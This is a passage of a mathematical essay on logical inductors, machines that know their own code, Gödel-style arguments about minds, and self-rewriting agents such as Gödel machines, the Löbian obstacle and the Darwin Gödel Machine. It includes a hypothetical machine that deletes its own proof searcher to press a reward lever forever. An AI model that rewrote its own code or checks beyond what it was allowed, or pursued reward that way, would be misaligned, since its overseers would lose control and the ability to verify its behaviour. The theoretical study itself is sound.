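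This trader needs one change, because the definition requires a trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. The requirement exists because of statements such as "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and its share is worth $1; otherwise it is false and the share is worthless. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold otherwise would profit at every possible price. A trader whose orders change gradually must do neither at some price in between. The trader in the last paragraph can meet the requirement by buying its share gradually as the price falls from 45 to 40 cents, and selling it gradually as the price rises from 55 to 60 cents. It still makes at least 10 cents on each round trip.

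### The algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for any process of deduction by constructing one:

1. List the efficiently computable traders. A program can do this by pairing every possible trading program with every polynomial time limit and cutting the program off when it reaches the limit.
2. Give each trader budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. For each budget, make a copy of the trader whose orders shrink whenever they could lose more than the budget in some plausible world.
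3. Combine the copies into one large trader, adding one more trader from the list each day. The copy of trader number k with a budget of b dollars gets the weight 1/2^(k+b), so all the copies together can lose at most $2.
4. On day n, search for prices at which the combined trader's new orders cannot gain more than 1/2^n dollars in any plausible world.

Such prices always exist. Consider a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the combined trader would buy, lowers it by the number the trader would sell, and keeps every price between $0 and $1. The rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot profit in any world. The search only has to come close to such prices.

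The combined trader can therefore never gain more than $1 in total. Suppose one trader on the list exploited the prices and could never lose more than $7. Its copy with a $7 budget would never have to shrink its orders, so its gains would grow without limit, even after being multiplied by the copy's fixed weight. The other copies could lose no more than $2 in total, so the combined trader would also gain without limit, which contradicts the $1 limit.

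Suppose two traders set the price of a statement. At a price of p dollars, trader A buys 0.9 − p shares and trader B buys 0.3 − p, where a negative number means selling, and A's orders count twice as much as B's. Their orders cancel when 2(0.9 − p) + (0.3 − p) = 0, which gives p = 0.7. If a proof of the statement then appears, A gains and B loses. Once B has used up its budget, it no longer affects the price.

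### Patterns that run ahead of proof

In the limit, the prices obey the rules of probability. The price of every theorem goes to 1, the price of every refutable statement goes to 0, and if A provably implies B, B's price ends up at least as high as A's. If the prices broke these rules, a trader could exploit them by waiting for a proof and then buying the underpriced statement every day.

A program can easily get theorems right in the limit by assigning every statement probability 0 and switching to 1 when it finds a proof. The more interesting results concern the probability a statement gets on the day it first comes up. Let Q be a program that takes a number n, runs for a very long time, and always prints 0, 1 or 2, although PA cannot prove this for all n at once. For each n, the record of the run is a proof that Q(n) prints 0, 1 or 2, but this proof may not appear until long after day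 n. Even so, the probability that a logical inductor assigns on day n to the statement about Q(n) tends to 1 as n grows.

If it didn't, a trader could buy a share whenever the price was below 95 cents, wait for the proof, collect the dollar and start again. It would never risk more than a dollar and would make at least 5 cents each time. The same argument works for any sequence of theorems that a program can write down quickly, however long the proofs are. Whether Q prints 0, 1 or 2 may remain unpredictable, but the sum of the prices of those three statements approaches $1.

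Some sequences have no pattern that a fast program can find. Garrabrant and colleagues take the digits of π at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so quickly that no computer could get past the first few. If no efficient method picks out places where a 7 is more or less likely than usual, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader could keep selling shares, paying out a dollar on about one in ten, and gain an average of 5 cents per share. It would have to keep its stakes small enough relative to its funds to survive a run of 7s. Nobody has proved that these digits are unpredictable in this way.

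Logical inductors are also calibrated in the long run. Suppose we take a sequence of statements that the theory can prove or refute, and collect those priced near 0.8 on the day they come up. If the fraction of them that are true settles down, it settles near 0.8. But the fraction may never settle. For example, one hard-to-predict digit might determine whether the next ten statements are true, another the next hundred, another the next thousand, and so on. A price of 0.5 for each statement is sensible, but after a long block of true statements it will look far too low. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this drift doesn't happen when a fast program can determine how earlier predictions turned out before the next one is due.

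### Independent statements and new axioms

If the theory neither proves nor refutes a statement, the statement's price always ends up strictly between 0 and 1. To see why it can't fall to 0, suppose a trader starts with $1 and spends 50 cents on one share when the price falls to 50 cents, 25 cents on another when the price falls to 25 cents, and so on. The trader can't lose more than its original dollar. But because the statement is independent, there is always a plausible world in which it is true and each share is worth $1. If the price went to 0, the trader would keep buying shares, and its value in that world would grow without limit. The same reasoning applied to the statement's negation shows that the price can't rise to 1.

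If the shortest program that writes out an independent statement is k bits long, the limit of the statement's probability stays at least C/2^k away from 0 and 1, for a constant C that depends on the inductor. The guaranteed distance is therefore larger for simple statements than for complicated ones. If a program can list an infinite set of axioms and they are consistent with the theory, the probability that all of them hold together stays above some positive number.

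This lets an agent try new axioms without committing to them. Dividing the probability of "A and B" by the probability of A gives the probability of B given A, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these conditional probabilities form a logical inductor for the theory with A added as an axiom. An agent can therefore compare what follows from several extensions of PA while relying on PA alone. But the probabilities are little help in deciding which extension is true. "PA is consistent" and "PA is inconsistent" are both independent of PA if it is consistent, so a logical inductor over PA assigns each a probability with a positive limit. The theorem does not guarantee that the limit for "PA is consistent" is high.

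### Consistency and halting

If PA is consistent, a logical inductor over PA does become confident that PA has no contradiction with a proof below a computable length limit. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability assigned on day n to "PA has no contradiction with a proof of f(n) symbols or fewer" tends to 1. Each of these statements is a theorem, because checking all the proofs up to a given length is a finite calculation, so this is another case of the inductor assigning high probability to theorems before they are proved. The same holds for stronger theories such as ZFC, if they are consistent.

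A program that presumed every theory consistent until it found a contradiction would also pass this test. But it would do badly on a list of theories whose contradictions all take very long to find. If a fast program can list these theories, the price of "theory n is inconsistent" on day n tends to 1, well before anyone could find the contradiction.

Halting works in a similar way. If a fast program generates programs that all halt, each statement "program n halts" is a theorem, and its probability on day n tends to 1. If it generates programs that never halt, the probability of "program n halts within f(n) steps" on day n tends to 0 for every computable f. But the probability of "program n halts" need not tend to 0, because the theory may be unable to prove that these programs run forever.

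The probability a logical inductor assigns to "Antihydra halts" tends to 1 if the machine halts and to 0 if PA proves that it doesn't. If PA leaves the question open, the machine runs forever, but the probability still tends to a value above 0. Checking more and more steps without seeing the machine halt would not bring it down to 0. A logical inductor cannot satisfy Gaifman's condition on universal statements, because no computable method can assign probabilities that satisfy both that condition and the ordinary rules of probability in the limit.

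### Statements about the prices themselves

A program computes the prices, so the inductor also prices statements about them, such as "the price of A today is between 0.3 and 0.4". Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor's prices for such statements become accurate, except when the price being described is too close to the edge of the range. For the statement "my price today is below 50 cents", the price tends to 50 cents. If it were often well below that, a trader could profit by buying on those days, because the statement would be true, and if it were often well above, a trader could profit by selling. No contradiction arises, because the inductor's information about its own price is too imprecise to determine which side of 50 cents it is on.

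*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) uses the same distinction between a fact and the computation needed to establish it. Its example is the statement that the exact probability a predictor should give lies in a certain interval. The data and the question determine whether this statement is true, but a predictor with limited computing resources will still assign it a probability between 0 and 1. Inferring such an interval from the predictor's output requires a known bound on its error. If the error is at most 0.02, for example, an output of 0.35 means that the exact value lies between 0.33 and 0.37.

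Statements about later prices lead to a form of self-trust, in which today's price of a statement comes to match the price the inductor expects it to have on a later day. Suppose a share cost 40 cents today, while today's prices for statements about its later price put that price at 60 cents on average. A trader could buy the share for 40 cents and sell for 60 cents a promise to pay whatever the share costs on the later day. Selling the share that day would cover the promise, leaving the trader 20 cents ahead whatever the later price. Similarly, given that the later price will be above 0.9, today's probability of the statement comes to be at least about 0.9.

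By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Logical inductors only partly avoid this obstacle. Their self-trust is approximate and concerns probabilities, and it holds because traders could otherwise exploit the prices, rather than because of a proof that later prices are right. It applies only to later prices in the same sequence, so an agent considering replacing its program with a different one would need a separate reason to trust the replacement.

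### Running time and long-run guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It finds each day's prices by brute force. With only 30 statements and 100 possible prices for each, there are 10^60 combinations, and the program has to check each one against the different ways the statements could be true or false. Allowing only faster traders would reduce the computation, but the prices would then not reflect patterns that slower traders could have found.

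There is also no computable bound on how long to wait that works for every statement. Suppose a program could compute, for each statement, a day from which its price stays within 1/4 of its limit. The price on that day would be at least 3/4 for every theorem and at most 1/4 for every refutable statement. We could then build the program C, which cannot exist. The same argument applies to any algorithm whose prices converge to 1 on theorems and 0 on refutable statements.

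Mercier and colleagues' complaint about limit-computable probabilities therefore applies to the limiting prices here as well. They end by saying that they are still unsure how to define a computable probability function that learns logic, and they do not cite *Logical Induction*. *Logical Induction* partly answers this question, if we accept a changing sequence of prices in place of a single function. Unlike a limit alone, the sequence comes with guarantees about the price of the nth statement on day n, but these guarantees also begin only after some unknown day.

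The criterion guarantees nothing about a single question on a particular day. Someone could set every price on day 23 to zero, and the sequence would still be a logical inductor. If the coin-toss model of Antihydra is sound, the estimate based on it is a better guide to that machine than any guarantee from the theorems.

Logical inductors also don't make decisions, even about what to calculate next. Agents that use one to choose actions may need epsilon-exploration (occasional random actions), which a later section covers. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the wish for a theory that accounts for the effort of thinking to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1967, but they don't supply such a theory.

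Even so, an agent can use probabilities for unproved statements to estimate what further thought is worth. Suppose it may accept or refuse a bet that pays $10 if a statement is true and costs $10 if it is false. At a probability of 0.5, the bet is worth nothing on average. If the agent could learn the answer first, it would accept only when the statement was true and make $5 on average, so it should be willing to spend up to $5 on finding out. At 0.98, accepting without knowing the answer is worth $9.60 and knowing it is worth $9.80, so the agent should spend no more than 20 cents. These figures assume that further thought will produce an answer. If the statement is independent of the agent's theory, searching for a proof in that theory is worth nothing, and the agent usually can't tell beforehand that the statement is independent.

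## A machine that knows its own code

If an idealised reasoner knows that everything it knows is true, it cannot know which program it is. This is surprising because a program can obtain its own source code, and nothing seems to stop a truthful program from also learning that it is truthful. William Reinhardt proved the result in 1985, and the proof takes only a few lines once we have said exactly what such a reasoner knows.

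### Knowledge as a list

Alexander (2011), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, imagines asking a machine to list everything it knows in the language of arithmetic, with one extra symbol, K, for "I know that". The list might include 1 + 1 = 2 and, later, K(1 + 1 = 2). The machine counts as knowing a sentence if it eventually lists it.

A machine is *factive* if everything it knows is true. A machine that lists nothing is trivially factive, but one that lists every sentence is not. A machine that lists exactly the consequences of PA is also factive, but it doesn't know that it is, because PA has no axioms about K.

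Epistemic arithmetic, a system that Stewart Shapiro and others developed, makes four assumptions about the machine, for all sentences A and B:

- If A is a truth of logic, then KA.
- If K(A → B) and KA, then KB.
- If KA, then A. (This is factivity.)
- If KA, then KKA.

The machine also knows the axioms of PA and these four assumptions. In particular, it knows its own factivity, meaning that for every A, it knows that KA → A.

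### The contradiction

Suppose program e lists exactly what the machine knows, and the machine knows this. So for every A, it knows that KA holds if and only if program e lists A. Gödel's diagonal lemma supplies a sentence D that PA proves equivalent to "program e never lists D". Alexander's streamlined version of Reinhardt's proof then goes as follows:

1. The machine knows that D is true if and only if program e never lists D, because PA proves it.
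2. It knows that KD holds if and only if program e lists D, because it knows its code.
3. It therefore knows that KD holds if and only if D is false.
4. It knows that KD → D, because it knows that it is factive.
5. If D were false, KD would hold by line 3, and D would be true by line 4. So D is true. The machine knows everything this argument uses, so it knows D.
6. Since the machine knows D, program e lists D, which makes D false. But the machine is factive, so D is true.

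Only line 4 uses the machine's knowledge of its own factivity. If the machine is factive without knowing it, the argument stops at line 3, and D is just a true sentence that the machine never lists.

Löb's theorem leads to the same conclusion. A machine that knows its code can replace "I know A" with "program e lists A", a statement about what its own theory proves. To know its own factivity, the machine would then have to prove that everything its theory proves is true, and no consistent theory can prove this about itself.

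A program runs into a problem when it accepts both that its code lists exactly what it knows and that everything it knows is true. Printing its source code doesn't commit it to either claim.

### Knowing that one is some machine

"I am a machine" can mean several things. Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, sets out the versions that Reinhardt distinguished:

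- **Weak mechanistic thesis:** some program lists exactly what I know.
- **Strong mechanistic thesis:** I know that some program lists exactly what I know.
- **Super-strong mechanistic thesis:** there is a particular program that I know lists exactly what I know.

The strong thesis says that the machine knows it is some machine, and the super-strong thesis adds that it knows which one. The contradiction above rules out the super-strong thesis. Reinhardt showed that the weak thesis is consistent with the assumptions about knowledge and conjectured that the strong one is too. Timothy Carlson proved the conjecture in 2000, so a truthful machine can know that it is truthful and that it is some machine. It also can't work out which machine it is by computation, because, as Cheng points out, Rice's theorem implies that no program can pick out the codes that list exactly what the machine knows.

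A machine that knows it is truthful, but not that it is a machine, is easy to build. Alexander builds one by listing everything that follows from PA and the basic assumptions about knowledge, including factivity. Carlson had to show that everything the machine knows can still be true when it also knows that it is a machine, and a direct proof of this is circular. To check just "if I know that 1 = 0, then 1 = 0", we have to show that the machine doesn't know 1 = 0, and so that all its axioms together are consistent.

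Carlson avoided the circle by dividing the machine's knowledge into levels. In this method, which *Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) explains, "I know A at level 5" means that A follows from the axioms that mention only levels below 5. The axiom "whatever I know at level 5 is true" mentions level 5, so it can be used only at higher levels. We can therefore prove that the levels are true one at a time, relying only on lower levels at each step.

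The levels are ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity, so after 0, 1, 2 and so on come ω, ω + 1 and more. The last step is to erase the levels, since the machine's actual knowledge has none. Carlson showed that at certain widely spaced levels, any proof that uses higher levels can be copied using only lower ones, so erasing the levels does no harm. *Fast-collapsing theories* (Alexander, 2013) proves a weaker form of the conjecture using elementary methods and a smaller range of ordinals.

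### Knowing one's code exactly

In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2013) gives up known factivity instead. Telling a machine its code is difficult because doing so changes the code. If we add the axiom "I am program 17" to program 17, we get a different program, perhaps number 23, and the axiom is false.

The recursion theorem solves this problem. We can write a program that starts by obtaining its own code, n, and then writes out these axioms:

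- the axioms of PA
- the assumptions about knowledge, except factivity
- for every A, "I know A if and only if program n lists A"
- for each axiom A on this list, KA, KKA and so on.

It then lists everything that follows from them. Program n therefore lists exactly what the machine knows, which makes the axiom about the machine's code true. The other axioms are also true, so everything that follows from the axioms is true, and the machine is factive. But the machine can't know that it is factive, because that would lead to the contradiction over D. Carlson's machines had to know that they were factive, and *The Rule of Global Necessitation (2012)* attributes the relative ease of the construction to this difference.

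We know that D is true and the machine doesn't, but knowing this takes no special human insight. A second machine with the extra axiom "everything program n lists is true" would also know D. Because it would be a different program, it would have its own sentence like D.

### Machines that trust one another

One machine can thus know the code and the truthfulness of another. Two machines cannot know both of these things about each other.

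Suppose machines A and B have codes a and b, each knows the other's code, and each knows that the other is truthful. Let D now be a sentence equivalent to "program a never lists D". Since B trusts A, B lists the sentence "if program a lists D, then D is true". A can run program b until this sentence appears, and since A trusts B, A accepts it. A can then argue, as in line 5 above, that if D were false, program a would list D, so D would be true. A therefore lists D. But A can also run program a, see D appear and conclude that D is false. A has then contradicted itself, without needing to know that a was its own code. The same contradiction arises in any larger circle of trust.

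Alexander's *Self-referential theories* shows what infinitely many machines can know about themselves and one another when they are ranked so that no chain can keep going down forever. For example, they could be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, with higher numbers ranked above lower ones. There are truthful machines that each know the exact code of every machine, including their own, and know that the machines ranked below them are truthful. There are also truthful machines that each know that they and the machines below them are truthful. Each of these knows the exact codes of only the machines below it, and knows that every other machine, including itself, has some code.

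An endless chain in which machine 0 trusts machine 1, machine 1 trusts machine 2, and so on is also impossible if the machines know some basic facts about ordinals. Programs can serve as names for many ordinals, and each machine can prove that some of these names are genuine. If machine 0 knows machine 1's code, it can write a program that lists all the names machine 1 ever proves genuine, and turn this program into a name for an ordinal larger than all of theirs. Because machine 0 trusts machine 1, it can prove that the new name is genuine. So the names machine 0 can prove genuine reach larger ordinals than machine 1's, machine 1's reach larger ordinals than machine 2's, and so on. This can't continue forever, because any set of ordinals has a smallest member, so there is no endless sequence of ever smaller ordinals.

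This argument needs the facts about ordinals. Without them, Alexander proves that some rankings with an infinite descent do allow truthful machines, though the proof is indirect and doesn't produce an example. (The next section considers a program that has to trust a successor using the same theory.)

### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel on minds

John Lucas argued in 1961 that people do not share the limits of machines. Suppose someone claims that a certain consistent machine matches Lucas's mathematical ability. Lucas argues that he can construct the machine's Gödel sentence and see that it is true, but the machine cannot prove it. He concludes that he is not that machine, and that the same argument works against any other machine.

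The weak point is "see that it is true". The sentence is true if the machine is consistent, but I may not know whether the machine is consistent, and no program can tell in general which machines are. A mechanical recipe can take any consistent machine and produce a true sentence that the machine cannot prove, but if the machine is inconsistent, the sentence may be false. Cheng takes from Stanisław Krajewski the result that the outputs of any such recipe, taken together, contradict one another. Let F be a program that, for every consistent machine, outputs a sentence that the machine doesn't list. If F's outputs were consistent, a machine that listed exactly those outputs would be consistent too, so F would output a sentence missing from that machine's list, which is impossible because the list contains all of F's outputs. So if Lucas applied the recipe to every machine and believed all the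 results, he would contradict himself.

Cheng also warns that one cannot always keep adding consistency statements to a theory. One example is the "self-hating" theory, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. Adding the statement that this theory is consistent produces a contradiction, because that statement implies that PA is consistent.

Paul Benacerraf replied in 1967 that Lucas's argument leaves open the possibility that a person is a machine but cannot find out which one. Carlson's theorem strengthens this reply, since it shows that a truthful machine can know that it is a machine.

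Roger Penrose published a more careful argument in 1994, which does not require knowing beforehand that the machine is consistent. Suppose I am machine F. Since what I know is true, F is sound, and so is F with the added axiom "I am F". The Gödel sentence of this larger theory must then be true. I derived that sentence from the assumption that I am F, so the larger theory should be able to derive it too. But no sound theory proves its own Gödel sentence, so I am not F.

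This argument must apply truth to statements that involve truth, and careless rules for doing so lead to the liar paradox. Peter Koellner reconstructed the argument in a theory of truth that avoids the paradox and found that the argument fails in that theory. Cheng notes that logicians don't agree on which such theory is best, so Koellner's reply is less conclusive than the replies to Lucas.

Gödel himself claimed less. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind surpasses every machine in mathematics, or there are arithmetical problems that the human mind can never solve, or both. Suppose that everything people can know about arithmetic is true, and that some program lists all of it. No program lists exactly the truths of arithmetic, so the list must leave out some true statement. It also leaves out that statement's negation, because the negation is false. So people could never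 settle whether the statement is true.

Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine, because people can keep finding new axioms, but he admitted that he couldn't prove it. Koellner's system proves the disjunction but neither proves nor refutes either half, even when both halves concern only arithmetic. Koellner thinks it likely that neither can ever be settled. For a computable agent, though, a program lists everything the agent knows, so if all of that is true, there is some arithmetical question the agent can never answer.

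### Agents that make mistakes

Real people and real software sometimes believe false things. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, argues that this undermines Gödel's argument as applied to people, because the argument needs a reasoner who never errs and uses only formal rules. Being nearly infallible is not enough, since a single contradiction would let a reasoner who uses only formal rules prove every sentence, including the statement of their own consistency. Charlesworth cites experiments in which a third of the participants gave estimates off by roughly 30,000 per cent.

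Charlesworth's Comprehensibility Theorem, published in 2006, allows agents to make mistakes. *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) summarises it roughly like this: if an agent A can correctly deduce certain facts about how correctly a piece of software S answers halting questions, then A can correctly deduce that S lacks A's own capability for answering them. "Correctly deduce" means, roughly, producing a proof in a suitable formal system. The system's rules must be sound, but A may use them badly much of the time, just as chess players can blunder without there being anything wrong with the rules of chess.

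A simple case uses the diagonal argument. Suppose A has proved that S is always right when it answers "never halts". Let P be a program that obtains its own code, uses S to check whether P halts, and halts exactly when S answers "never halts". If S gave that answer, P would halt and the answer would be wrong. A can therefore deduce that S doesn't give that answer and that P runs forever. A has settled a question that S answers wrongly or not at all, even if A makes mistakes elsewhere. Charlesworth's theorem also covers software that is sometimes wrong.

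If S were A's own program, A would have correctly deduced that it lacks its own capability, which is impossible. So no agent can correctly deduce the required facts about itself. Charlesworth concludes that no agent can fully understand itself, but that conclusion relies on Donald Knuth's view that we understand something only when we can express it as an algorithm. People usually mean less by self-understanding. For example, knowing that you buy too much when you shop hungry is useful self-knowledge, and it doesn't require proving anything about your own program.

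Real agents also don't know everything that follows from what they know. This gives them limited protection, because the contradiction over D takes only six lines to derive, and an agent that accepted both general claims about itself could reach it quickly. It is safer for the agent to reject the claim that all its beliefs are true, which an agent that makes mistakes has no good reason to accept anyway. A program can report exactly which version of its code it is running and add that some of its beliefs are probably wrong.

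An agent can also know that part of its own reasoning is sound. ZFC proves that everything PA proves about the natural numbers is true, so an agent that reasons in ZFC can know its own code and also know that whatever it derives from PA alone is true. It can't extend this guarantee to everything it derives from ZFC.

Exploration, in the sense of trying actions to learn their effects, would not remove the limit. Suppose an engineer shows Carlson's machine the file it runs from, and the machine checks a million of its own outputs against the file without finding a mismatch. The machine would then have good evidence that the file is its code, and could treat this as very probable. But if it added this to what it knows, it would have to either give up its claim to know only truths or contradict itself. Further tests would leave it with the same choice.

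## A program that rewrites itself

A program can edit the file that holds its own code as easily as any other file. Deciding which edits to keep is harder. If an edit damages the part of the program that evaluates edits, the program may then accept many bad ones, so it needs some reason to trust its next version before switching to it. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed letting a program rewrite any part of itself, but only after it proves that the rewrite is worthwhile.

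### The parts of a Gödel machine

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. One is a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and may be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other is a proof searcher. Besides the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability, it has axioms about:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory
- the machine's own initial code
- the environment, as far as the designer knows anything about it
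- the costs and rewards of what the machine does
- the utility function, which is typically the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life.

A program can obtain its own source, so its code can contain a description of itself without circularity. The machine can also read parts of its memory, including recent inputs, and add what it reads as new theorems.

The searcher generates candidate rewrites, which are programs that can overwrite almost anything in the machine, including the searcher itself. For each candidate, it looks for a proof of a target theorem, which states that running the rewrite at a certain time has higher expected utility than carrying on unchanged. That time is slightly in the future, to allow for checking and switching. When the searcher finds a proof, the machine runs the rewrite.

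The search tries many proof-building programs, giving each a probability and a proportional share of the running time. If a program with probability P finds the proof in f steps, the whole search takes f/P steps, up to a constant factor. So if that program has a probability of one in a billion and needs a thousand steps, the search takes on the order of a trillion steps.

Schmidhuber claims that every such rewrite is globally optimal. The alternative to switching is to keep searching, and the value of that includes every rewrite the search would find later. This keeps the machine from taking a small improvement that would make it miss a larger gain. Suppose a machine will run for 100 days and earns 5 units a day, and after a week its searcher would find a rewrite that earns 10 a day. Continuing to search is then worth 7 × 5 + 93 × 10 = 965 units. A rewrite that earns 6 a day but deletes the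 searcher is worth only 600, so its target theorem is false. A rewrite that earns 6 a day and keeps the searcher is worth 972, so the machine should adopt it.

"Globally optimal" therefore means that switching now beats waiting for a later rewrite. The new program need not be the best one possible, because the machine ignores any better program that it cannot prove is better. Schmidhuber accepts this limit and argues that people could not do much about unprovable improvements either. Rewriting also does not let the machine compute anything uncomputable. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats the searcher and every program it proposes as parts of one changing state, so the sequence of versions is still a single computation.

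The theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, but it requires them to be sound. Axioms can include the false statement that PA is inconsistent and still be consistent themselves. Suppose a machine with such axioms has unlimited time and will receive an enormous prize if it ever finds a contradiction in PA. It could prove that it should drop everything else and look for one, and it would then search forever.

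### One parent and one child

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what they called the Löbian obstacle, a problem for any machine that approves its successors by proof. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* gives a short account of it.

Suppose a parent machine looks after a greenhouse, and its goal G is that the plants survive the winter. It acts only when its theory T proves that the action leads to G. The parent is about to hand over to a child, a faster machine that follows the same rule with the same theory. The child will have a panel of switches, and it will press one only after finding a proof in T that pressing it leads to G. (If it finds no proof, it calls the gardener, and the parent has already proved that this would be fine.)

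Before handing over, the parent must prove that the plants will survive whichever switch the child presses. Take any switch a:

1. The parent knows the child's code, so T proves: if the child presses a, then T proves "if the child presses a, then G".
2. The parent needs T to prove: if the child presses a, then G.
3. To get from line 1 to line 2, the parent needs T to prove: if T proves "if the child presses a, then G", then that statement is true.
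4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it already proves "if the child presses a, then G".

So the general principle doesn't help the parent, which would have to approve every switch separately, including the one that turns off the heating. If T did prove that pressing this switch leads to G, the child could find the proof and press the switch. If a theory proved the principle in line 3 for every statement, including 1 = 0, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 1 = 0.

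This is odd, because the parent would press a switch itself if it found such a proof. It can also check any proof the child shows it, and if it can work out which switch the child will press, it may be able to prove in advance that the choice is good. But it cannot approve the child's choices in general before knowing what they are. This is a serious limitation, since the point of building a faster child is to find proofs the parent hasn't found.

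A designer could add a rule allowing the parent to build any child that acts only on proofs in T. The parent would then follow the rule without having shown that it serves the goal, and the rule would never allow the parent to build a child that reasons in a better theory.

### Weaker children, unknown numbers and probabilities

One solution is to give the child a weaker theory. Let T₀ be PA, let T₁ be T₀ plus every axiom of the form "if T₀ proves A, then A", and build T₂, T₃ and so on in the same way. A parent that uses T₃ can approve a child that uses T₂, because T₃ contains the principle that the parent needs in line 3, applied to T₂. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the two theories are different.

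However, each generation must use a weaker theory than the one before. The child can approve a grandchild that uses T₁, and the grandchild can approve a machine that uses T₀, but that machine can't approve a successor in this way. Starting with a higher-numbered theory only delays this. A machine that began with theory number 1,000,000 and rewrote itself once a second would reach T₀ in less than twelve days. Numbering the theories by ordinals doesn't help either, since every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, as we saw with machines that trust one another.

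Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also proposed a method they called parametric polymorphism, after a term for program code that works with many types of data. The theory T gets a new symbol, κ, which stands for some natural number that the axioms don't specify. For every statement A(κ), T has the axiom:

*If κ is greater than 0 and T proves A(κ), then A(κ − 1) is true.*

These axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. When κ is 0, they require nothing, so they are true. Everything T proves is therefore true when κ is 0, which is what the axioms require when κ is 1. The same argument then shows that they are true when κ is 2, when κ is 3, and so on.

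Under a different rule, each machine acts only if T proves that the plants will then survive for at least κ days. If κ is 0, a parent whose child takes over tomorrow has nothing to prove. If κ is greater than 0, the child will act tomorrow only on a proof that the plants survive for κ days from then. The new axiom lets the parent conclude that they survive for κ − 1 days from then. If the parent can check that they also survive today, that makes the κ days its own rule requires. The child can approve a grandchild in the same way, and no generation has a weaker theory than its parent.

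This works because we can divide "the plants survive" into days. It fails for a goal such as "somebody eventually repots the orchid", because the parent can then conclude that the child's action achieves the goal only if κ is greater than 0, which T doesn't prove. If we weaken the rule to "the goal is achieved if κ is greater than 0", the parent needs κ to be greater than 1, and each generation again needs a stronger assumption than the next. The approach fails for good reason, since if every machine could prove that its successor would get the orchid repotted, each could leave the job to the next, and nobody would ever do it. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

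A third proposal, by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász in 2013, replaces proof with probability. They showed that an agent can follow the ordinary rules of probability and also describe its own probabilities almost exactly. Whenever its probability for a statement lies strictly between two fractions, the agent is certain that the probability lies between them. But the agent also assigns probability 1 to every theorem of arithmetic and 0 to every refutable statement, and no program can compute such probabilities.

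Even an agent that had them could not trust them completely. Let L be the sentence "my probability for L is at most 0.5". The only stable probability for L is 0.5, as with the similar sentence about a logical inductor's own price, so the agent also gives 0.5 to the negation of L, "my probability for L is above 0.5". If it then learns that a child with the same probabilities puts L above 0.5, it should conclude that L is false rather than become more confident in L.

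Logical inductors are computable and have an approximate form of self-trust, but it covers only their later prices. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* concludes that none of the proposals was fully satisfactory as of 2026.

### Does the Gödel machine meet the obstacle?

Schmidhuber's paper appeared ten years before Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's and doesn't cite Löb. Schmidhuber does consider the worry that a later rewrite might be destructive, and replies that the machine makes a rewrite only if it is provably useful for all the later rewrites it affects. But the new version will make those later rewrites when it finds proofs in T, so the machine has to prove something about the results of acting on proofs in T.

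For some rewrites this is easy. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine earns the greatest possible reward by pressing a lever forever. It can delete its proof searcher and start pressing, and it doesn't need to trust later proofs because the new version will never act on one. The machine might instead change only its problem solver. If the searcher then makes the same later rewrites at the same times as it would have without the change, the machine can compare the futures with and without the change without determining whether those rewrites are good.

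Speeding up the searcher is harder. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worthwhile. But a faster searcher only brings later rewrites forward, so its value depends on whether those rewrites are improvements. If T were inconsistent, it would prove every target theorem, and the faster searcher might reach a ruinous rewrite sooner. Suppose T can prove that speeding up the searcher isn't worthwhile if T is inconsistent. A proof in T that the speedup is worthwhile would then give a proof in T that T is consistent, which is impossible if T is consistent. So the machine could not make this rewrite, however useful it was.

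The probabilities in the target theorem's expected utility concern the environment, so they don't allow the machine to treat T as 99 per cent likely to be consistent. Schmidhuber does describe a version for unreliable hardware in which theorems are only probably true, and he notes that it avoids some problems of consistency.

If the machine's lifetime is finite and known, the obstacle becomes computing time. The new version can then find only proofs up to a certain length, and T can establish what all of these lead to by going through them one by one. But this takes far longer than the new version's own search, so the machine would be better off running that search. Schmidhuber similarly considers Rice's theorem irrelevant to a machine that deals with a limited number of events, because the theorem concerns infinite classes of programs.

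A Gödel machine is also poorly suited to exploring by trying new axioms. In Schmidhuber's example of a machine that changes its axioms, the new ones are theorems that already follow from the old, so they speed up the search without making anything new provable. The machine can explore by trying actions to learn their effects, if it can prove that an experiment gains more on average than it loses. The reason for such an experiment is uncertainty about the environment, not incompleteness.

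One recent proposal still requires proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a set of axioms and a utility function to a self-improving program, and claims that the result is equivalent to a Gödel machine and just as optimal. If so, it has the same problem with later proofs.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Most current self-improving systems use tests instead. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one built around a coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files to solve programming tasks. The agent rewrites its own code, such as its editing tools and the steps it follows, but does not change the language model.

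The system starts with one simple agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. It repeats four steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children. Every agent in the archive always has some chance.
2. Have the parent study the records of its own attempts at the test tasks and propose a new feature.
3. Have the parent write the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
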